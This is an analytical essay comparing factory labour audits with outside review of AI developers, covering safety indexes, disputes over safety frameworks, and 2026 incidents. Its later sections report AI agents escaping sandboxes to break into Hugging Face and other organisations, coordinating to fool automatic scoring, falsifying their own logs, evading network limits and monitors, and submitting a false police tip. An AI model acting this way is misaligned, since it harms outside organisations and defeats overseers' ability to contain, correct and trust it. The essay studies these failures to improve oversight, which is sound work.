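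Outside auditors found an average of 3.7 new violations in countries where the retailer also used its own auditors, compared with 2.9 where outside firms did nearly all the work. Palmarozzo suggests that the retailer's staff could easily revisit a factory to check an outside auditor's report, and that the firms knew the retailer could replace them. If so, the possibility of a repeat visit made outside auditors more careful even when nobody carried one out.

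### What a certificate is worth

Studies that rely on violation counts have a basic weakness, because the auditors under study also produced the numbers. *Self-Regulation for Reputation-Sensitive Buyers* (Distelhorst, Stroehle and Yang, 2025) avoids this problem by studying the SA8000 certificate in China with official data on large industrial firms in the early 2000s, including wages and sales. The study tracked 199 companies that gained the certificate between 1998 and 2008, according to the blog post *Companies That Self-Regulate Benefit In Commercial Ways Too*.

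These companies already paid higher wages than comparable firms before they were certified. Afterwards they hired more people and sold more abroad, where buyers care more about their reputations. Yet Distelhorst and colleagues found no evidence that certification raised wages further.

The certificate therefore gave buyers some accurate information about wages, despite worries that certifiers were open to corruption. Better employers were more likely to hold it, but it apparently did not make them better. A buyer could sensibly have used it to choose between two suppliers. Wages are only one part of the standard, however. Ali Enterprises in Karachi held the same certificate when its workers died behind locked exits, and a study of average pay can't show how often certified factories have such hazards.

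Follow-up audits by another scheme give a rough idea of how long a certificate stays accurate. Worldwide Responsible Accredited Production (WRAP), which has certified nearly 3,000 factories, audited 629 certified sites again in 2019. About a third had new problems that required a correction plan or, in extreme cases, the loss of the certificate, according to figures WRAP gave Bennett and colleagues. Most of the problems concerned health and safety, wages or security. The figures don't separate faults that the first auditor missed from faults that appeared later, but the distinction matters little to a buyer relying on the certificate.

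### Recording the same facts for AI reviews

Researchers could study outside reviews of AI models in a similar way if somebody recorded the circumstances of each review. Who paid is the easiest to record, but a useful record would also include free computing credits and any other work the reviewer does for the developer. For repeat reviews, it would need to show separately whether the organisation and the people had changed, because Palmarozzo found separate benefits from changing each.

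A record of a reviewer's days of access should also include the kind of access. In another chapter, Palmarozzo compared remote and on-site audits of companies' management systems and found that remote auditors reported fewer violations, possibly because they had more trouble getting information. Most outside evaluators of AI models work remotely, with the same access as ordinary users.

Advance notice is harder to define. A developer always knows about a pre-release review, because it has to supply the model. But how far in advance it knows which tests the reviewer will run can vary. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it without warning, but by then the public is already using it.

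An audit firm's database records who paid for each factory visit, the auditor's history, what access the auditor had and how much notice the factory received. There seems to be no public register that records the same facts for every AI safety review, though individual documents contain some of them, such as METR's list of the material it received from Anthropic.

Even a complete register would contain too few reviews for this kind of statistical analysis for years. With nearly 17,000 audits, Short and colleagues could measure the effect of payment to within about 5 percentage points either way. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. With 168 similar reviews, a hundredth as many, the margin would therefore be about 50 points, and an effect of 8% would be undetectable. AI reviewers also have no common list of yes-or-no questions, so researchers could not simply count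 what each one found.

A register would still let the reader of a single review see who paid for it and how long the reviewer had. To learn how much reviewers miss, developers could give the same version of a model to two teams that don't share their results. Each review would be a backcheck on the other. Any serious problem that only one team reported would be either a false alarm or something the other had missed. A few such pairs might reveal more than a long list of single reviews.

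## Comparing AI developers' documents with their own commitments

There are still too few outside reviews of AI models for statistical analysis, but AI developers publish a great deal about their own conduct, and anyone can compare these documents. A researcher can take a developer's published promise and score how far its later publications show that it kept the promise. For instance, if a developer has promised to test every major update, the researcher checks whether each update came with new test results.

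Comparing an AI developer's documents with its own commitments is much like a factory auditor's comparison of time sheets with wage slips. It requires no access to the company, and a reader who doubts the result can repeat it. It has the same weakness as the factory check, in which carefully falsified records can agree with everything else the auditor sees.

### Two indexes

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), twice a year. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents, press reports and test results up to 3 June, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, using an absolute standard rather than ranking them against each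 other. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average across the six areas, with an A worth 4.0.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
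| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | No |

Under this grading, a company can lose marks for breaking a promise, for never having made one, or for a model that does badly on safety benchmarks. A single grade is therefore not a compliance rate and is hard to interpret. Alibaba Cloud ranks above xAI overall, even though xAI has published a safety framework and Alibaba Cloud has not. This is mainly because xAI got an F for current harms, an area that covers benchmarks and serious incidents.

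The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades. They found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that some developers pay the outsiders who test their models. Only OpenAI disclosed when external testing took place relative to its own staff's use of a model, and it said the testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers also compared whistleblowing policies with what had happened to people who spoke up, and judged that the two did not match at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Alibaba. Meta did worst, because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

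The reviewers were volunteers, according to the Future of Life Institute, and no developer chose or paid them, so they could criticise a developer without risking the loss of a client. But they had no inside access. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". A factory auditor, by contrast, usually has access to the site but has a client to please.

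The institute's choice of indicators also reflects its own views. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could reasonably refuse to endorse that call and still be open about its tests. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether all the reviewers preferred Anthropic to OpenAI or one reviewer's strong preference made the difference.

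The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. They may be more careful than the rest, but their answers also gave the reviewers more to credit. Five companies also took part in the previous edition, and Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called their participation a win for transparency. xAI did not reply this time.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, has the narrower aim of scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. According to CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers wrote those for the other six, including Anthropic.

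IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, Mistral 18 and Midjourney 14. Aigazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* treats the lower average as a sign that the industry is becoming more secretive. That may be true, but the researchers also added indicators and made several existing ones stricter, so a company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points. A high score is also weak evidence of safety, because a company could in principle earn one by fully documenting a dangerous model.

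### What test reports leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final, and that a colleague reviewed his work. Reports on AI models rarely include this sort of information.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) read 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside reviewers. They checked each report for nine kinds of background information that earlier research had recommended including, and gave each kind 2 points for a full account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. They scored only the reporting, so a report could get 2 points for stating that nobody had reviewed its methods and explaining why.

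The reports' average score was 0.86. They did fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and on the limitations of the work (1.30). They did badly on what access and resources the evaluators had (0.35), and worst on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). On this last point, 17 of the 20 reports gave no information and the other three gave the minimum. Outside reviewers did no better on it than developers. METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute all scored zero in every report that Staufer and colleagues examined.

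In factory audits, who chooses and pays the auditor affects what the auditor reports, so readers of these 20 documents needed that information and didn't have it. Disclosure may have improved since then. For example, METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report lists the material METR's staff had received.

### Promises to governments

Governments have collected promises from AI developers since July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models before release and to report publicly on what the models could do. The commitments set no thresholds for test results, so an outsider could check whether a company had published a report, but not whether the results should have stopped a release.

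The next round of commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, was more specific. The major American developers promised to maintain safety frameworks with risk thresholds, to name the measures that each threshold would trigger, and to follow them. xAI's first draft, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog on AI companies' safety policies, xAI published a fuller version only in August, six months past its own deadline. When the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral still had no framework.

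According to Gallagher, the International AI Safety Report 2026 counted 12 frontier AI companies that had published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The report, guided by more than 100 experts from 30 countries, also found that nobody could yet say how well the frameworks work, and that outsiders had done little to assess whether companies follow them.

Four disputes from late 2025 and early 2026 show what is involved in comparing a developer's documents with its commitments. In one, the rule was unclear. In two, the developer seems not to have applied its rule, and in the fourth, the developer changed its rule. Much of the evidence comes from the Midas Project, which brought the complaints.

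### An unclear rule: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A table lists the capabilities that count at each level, the risk they create and the safeguards they require. If a model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before using it on a large scale inside the company. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by evading the company's controls.

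The column of required safeguards contains no further condition. But the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, mentions models that can escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The company wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a report on misalignment safeguards, because the monitoring examines the model's work only afterwards and so cannot prevent harm. In a note in the same passage, OpenAI explained that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards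 only for a model that also had long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

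OpenAI's framework was already ambiguous before the event. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary from April 2025, concluded that a High rating in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but called the framework unclear about whether long-range autonomy was the real trigger.

Still, the critics' reading fits the document better. A second table in the framework covers long-range autonomy and lists, as a potential response, a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines this ability with a High rating in any category. Each rule has its own purpose on the critics' reading, because a High rating in cybersecurity triggers the safeguards by itself, while a High rating in biology does so only together with long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity rule adds little to the autonomy rule.

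OpenAI also treated two similar gaps in its knowledge differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but could not rule it out, so it took the cautious view. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but there it accepted proxy tests and its own staff's judgment as sufficient. The same system card reports some contrary evidence from a US government testing centre, which found that the model was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. This does not meet OpenAI's definition, because it does not show that the model could carry out an attack unaided, but it is a reason for doubt.

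Nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for settling the question before the release. OpenAI wrote the sentence and also decided what it meant, at a time when the stricter meaning would have been inconvenient.

A similar dispute followed in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quotes several critics who thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. The founder of the Midas Project thought the models had done so on a plain reading, but conceded that this phrase was open to argument. OpenAI did not say whether they had reached the Critical level,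 but promised a technical report. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI would find it harder to repeat its February defence for them, although this proves nothing about the older GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Rules not applied: Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1

Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems, on 12 February 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and a score more than twice as high seems to meet that condition.

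Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any evaluations of the new Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had run additional evaluations and that these showed the model was safe enough to release. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, and that the public had used a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

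The inference is plausible, but Gallagher's account does not confirm it. Google may also have kept its promise, if the additional evaluations took place before the launch and covered the right dangers. The two replies are hard to reconcile, though, because it is not clear why Google ran more evaluations if the old ones were enough. If they were not enough, readers needed the new results on launch day. A model card that comes a week late leaves users in the same position as a buyer whose factory has added a production line since the last audit, because the old report may be accurate and still not describe what they are using.

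xAI's case is simpler, because its rule contained a number. In the framework it published in August 2025, xAI set a limit based on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. If a model lied more than 50% of the time, xAI would not deploy it. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

xAI replied that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. There is something to be said for this. Programmers mostly ask a coding model for code, and they can run the code to see whether it works. But as Gallagher points out, the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A model that lies about whether it has run a test or deleted a file can do real damage before anyone notices. As Gallagher describes the limit, it made no exception for coding models, and xAI could have written one in a week earlier.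 Of the four disputes, this is the clearest breach.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, whose score Gallagher gives as 49%, just inside the limit. Such a narrow pass is weak evidence. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about three points in either direction, so a model that scores 49% may well lie more than half the time. A developer can also keep adjusting a model until it passes a known test, without making it more honest elsewhere.

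### A changed rule: Anthropic's version 3.0

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if the required safeguards were not ready in time. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky described the pressure that the old rule had put on the company's judgments.

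Anthropic announced the change, which is better than quietly breaking the promise. Its argument about competitors was serious, but it knew about them when it made the promise. Gallagher cites two analysts, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Anyone who trusted Anthropic's models more because of the promised pause was relying on a rule that the company could cancel before having to follow it.

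The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. One of its reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

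A researcher who checks only whether a developer follows its current rules will miss this. Anthropic would have broken version 2 by releasing a model without the safeguards that version required, but the same release might comply fully with version 3. Researchers therefore have to compare each framework with the previous version as well as with the developer's conduct.

According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised in its first framework that qualified third parties would audit its evaluation results, then ignored the promise. In the 2025 version, outsiders review a launch only if OpenAI decides the launch warrants it. OpenAI also seems to have dropped a commitment to test versions of its models that it had specially trained for misuse, and did not highlight this among the changes.

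Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, because it defines levels of risk without attaching any binding safeguards to them. The law therefore enforces the vague framework rather than the detailed Responsible Scaling Policy.

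This is a predictable response to a law that makes a company liable for whatever it promises. OpenAI followed with its own compliance document in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond what the law requires.

A compliance document can set a lower threshold for harm than a developer's own framework, even if it is weaker in other ways. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The company's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A reader who wants to know what a developer has promised now has to read both documents and keep track of which promises a court could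 enforce.

### What agreement between documents cannot show

Comparing developers' documents with their own commitments favors developers that promise little, and a developer with no safety framework has none to violate. Suppose one developer keeps 17 of its 20 specific promises, while another keeps all four of its vague ones. The first scores 85% for compliance and the second 100%, although the first kept 13 more promises.

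*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of the framework's text. One passage that supports this conclusion lets OpenAI's leadership reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, so if the leaders overruled the group and released a model anyway, they would still have followed the framework.

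The indexes partly correct for this by grading what developers promise as well as what they do, so DeepSeek and Mistral get an F for safety frameworks rather than a clean record. Reviewers at the Future of Life Institute complain that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. xAI did publish a number, which made its breach the easiest to prove. Other developers might conclude from the dispute that they should avoid numbers.

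Auditors alone would not solve the problem. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its own compliance framework, because it designed the framework to be easy to pass. In American financial reporting, an independent board under a federal regulator writes the accounting rules used in company audits. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to write good standards, and that SB 53 is better because it leaves the standards to people who know the technology. He may be right about lawmakers, but a standards board could employ the same experts without asking them to judge their own employer.

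Frank developers are also at a disadvantage. The Midas Project's case against OpenAI was strong partly because OpenAI had written in its own system card that its monitoring fell short. If OpenAI had left out that admission, outsiders would have known less and the company would have looked better.

The four disputes also don't show how often developers break their promises, because the Midas Project looks for violations and nobody seems to have counted the promises that developers kept over the same months. Some breaches may not show up in any document. If a developer promised to run a test, skipped it and reported a pass, comparing the promise with the report wouldn't reveal the breach.

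## Incidents and outside reviews at AI developers

Comparing a developer's documents can't reveal a problem that the developer left out of all of them or never noticed. Such problems are usually discovered when something goes wrong outside the company, or when the company gives an outsider access. Both happened several times in 2026, mostly at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the dates help show what each company knew and when.

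### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into computer systems. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment, to keep them off the internet. AI agents running on these models escaped the sandbox, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download.

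Hugging Face detected the attack first, with the help of its own AI-based monitoring. It announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing who was behind it, and also reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about a separate attack by agents on its own research systems. While investigating that attack, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July the two companies matched their evidence. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI identified itself as the source of the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

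OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists earlier warnings. In May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the weak points it had found. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

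The public had to wait for these details. In late July an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company would release a technical report after completing a review with outside advisers. A few days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts. OpenAI eventually published a detailed report, and most of the embarrassing dates above come from it.

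A model can do harm before it has a system card, or without ever getting one. The model that did most of the damage had none, because only a few OpenAI staff used it and the company never meant to release it. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but the test used a version without the product's safeguards, so any claim about the product with safeguards would not have applied to it.

OpenAI had already found a related weakness in its pre-release tests. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes letting a few staff use a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests.

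### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

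Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the exercises, the models did have access, and neither company knew it.

The July account was fairly reassuring. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than misaligned behaviour, because it was arguably reasonable for the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

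On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of this. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The newest model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its restraint in July may have been luck. Anthropic now blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

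Anthropic had reported milder forms of both faults in its system cards. Claude Fable 5, for example, had called price fixing unethical and then found excuses for doing it in a simulated business. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had recklessly searched for users' credentials. A careful reader of the cards would have known that Claude models sometimes behaved like this, but not how far they might go. Anthropic didn't know either, and wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

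The September report also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July review had missed a whole set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR's upcoming review of the incidents. Preparing for an outside review thus exposed an incident before that review had started. Palmarozzo suggested a similar effect in factories, where outside auditors seemed to work more carefully if the retailer could easily send its own staff to check.

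Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding known cases is a useful test, but four is a very small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The known cases may also be the easiest to find. When Anthropic tested one set of new automated monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

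According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report carried by Rep. Lieu's office, Meta disclosed an intrusion in August similar to those at Anthropic and OpenAI and attributed it to an outside testing company's misconfiguration.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might have information about one of them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

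An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip through a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. Anthropic took more than two months to find out, according to reports relayed in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). The company told the police on 7 October, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model submitted the form. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but they called the delay "unacceptable".

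Anthropic published the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with several others. In these, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction on data that required payment or a token, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that a model also submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before that step. Anthropic rated the real-world impact of all these cases as "minimal" and considered them much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It briefed the White House and notified every agency involved, but did not name the organisations, partly at their request. Outsiders therefore can't check that rating for most of the cases, though the Philadelphia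 police gave their own account.

An accurate system card can still leave room for many such incidents, because it often reports bad behaviour as a rate. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the card for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. At just under that rate, 100 million responses would include nearly 10,000 cases. A factory can unlock an exit once an auditor finds it locked, but a developer that measures a low rate of misbehaviour still doesn't know where or when the next case will occur. It therefore needs to monitor the model in use as well as test it beforehand.

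### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training environments got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI says its monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today). The company published an account on 25 September and announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its newest models.

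Detection was much faster than in July, but stopping the model may have been harder. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed.

Journalists disagreed about what caused the pause. TechSpot linked it to the escape on 20 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked it to agents' unexpected activity on government websites and noted that it was OpenAI's second pause in three months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, one kind of training, during which the company tightened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

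This time, too, no system card had made claims about the model, which was an internal research model. But on 28 September OpenAI did delay the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers had raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI weighed this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A self-assessment that delays a product is more credible than one that never works against the developer's interests, although outsiders can't see how close the decision was.

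| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer published it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR |
| Three other break-ins by Claude models | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
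| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI later traced it to its agents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | 18 July | More than two months later | 9 October | Anthropic found it and told the police |
| OpenAI's agent reaches the internet | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | 25 September | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert |

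The incidents took between 15 minutes and seven months to discover, and the most recent one was discovered fastest. Monitoring may have improved, since both companies extended theirs over the summer. But the pattern also has a statistical explanation, because the table can include only incidents that have already been discovered. Any late-September incident known by early December must have been discovered within about ten weeks. One that takes seven months to discover will not appear in a table like this until spring.

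### What outside reviewers were allowed to see

The most detailed outside account of an incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the Hugging Face intrusion. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

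OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited the team back twice and gave it a fuller set of transcripts. Even so, three people working ten hours a day for six days would have had about eight minutes for each transcript, and every one was extremely long. METR left much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

METR agrees with OpenAI that agents coordinated an attack to get better results on their tests. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI wrote that the agents expected Hugging Face to hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scoring worked so they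 could fool it, and were less interested in stealing answers.

METR also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. If the model under test can alter some of the automatic logs, they have less of an advantage over factory records.

OpenAI decided what METR could investigate. The scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, and METR looked mostly at the period from 7 July. The scope excluded the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and how the company had handled its investigation. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and was not asked to confirm it. Only OpenAI has explained why staff let the tests continue after the June alert, which may be the most important question for anyone deciding how far to trust the company.

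OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although METR had used more than a hundred in a private version. In return, METR could describe the terms of the review and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had not. Such a statement is valuable because readers cannot see the removed material themselves.

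METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that its staff knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. Few factory auditors have admitted under their own names that such pressure affected their judgment. Brundage and colleagues had warned about this pressure, which arose even though METR had accepted no fee.

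METR's agreement with Anthropic about the break-ins is more generous. It initially runs for eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), Anthropic announced the agreement one day after the Financial Times revealed that the company had not given its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing before release.

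AISI, the British government's testing body, reported on 4 August that the previous model, Mythos 5, had gone beyond the intended limits of an AISI cybersecurity exercise in nine of 43 runs and had affected real people and organisations. AISI shared responsibility for the harm because it had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, alongside an independent report. Anthropic accepted AISI's basic finding that the actions were unsanctioned.

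AISI, a government body, could not count on getting Anthropic's next model just after publishing an unwelcome result, though the order of events doesn't show that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the report. A factory can drop a strict auditor in the same way, but in this case a newspaper noticed and a member of parliament complained in public within days.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex included a test result from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's equivalent of AISI, that cast some doubt on the company's own view of the model. OpenAI deserves credit for including the result, but readers who learn of an outside test through a system card depend on the developer to report it accurately.

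### Reviews of risk before anything goes wrong

In October 2025, METR also reviewed a report in which Anthropic (2025) argued that its models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so the reviewers could judge what ordinary readers were missing.

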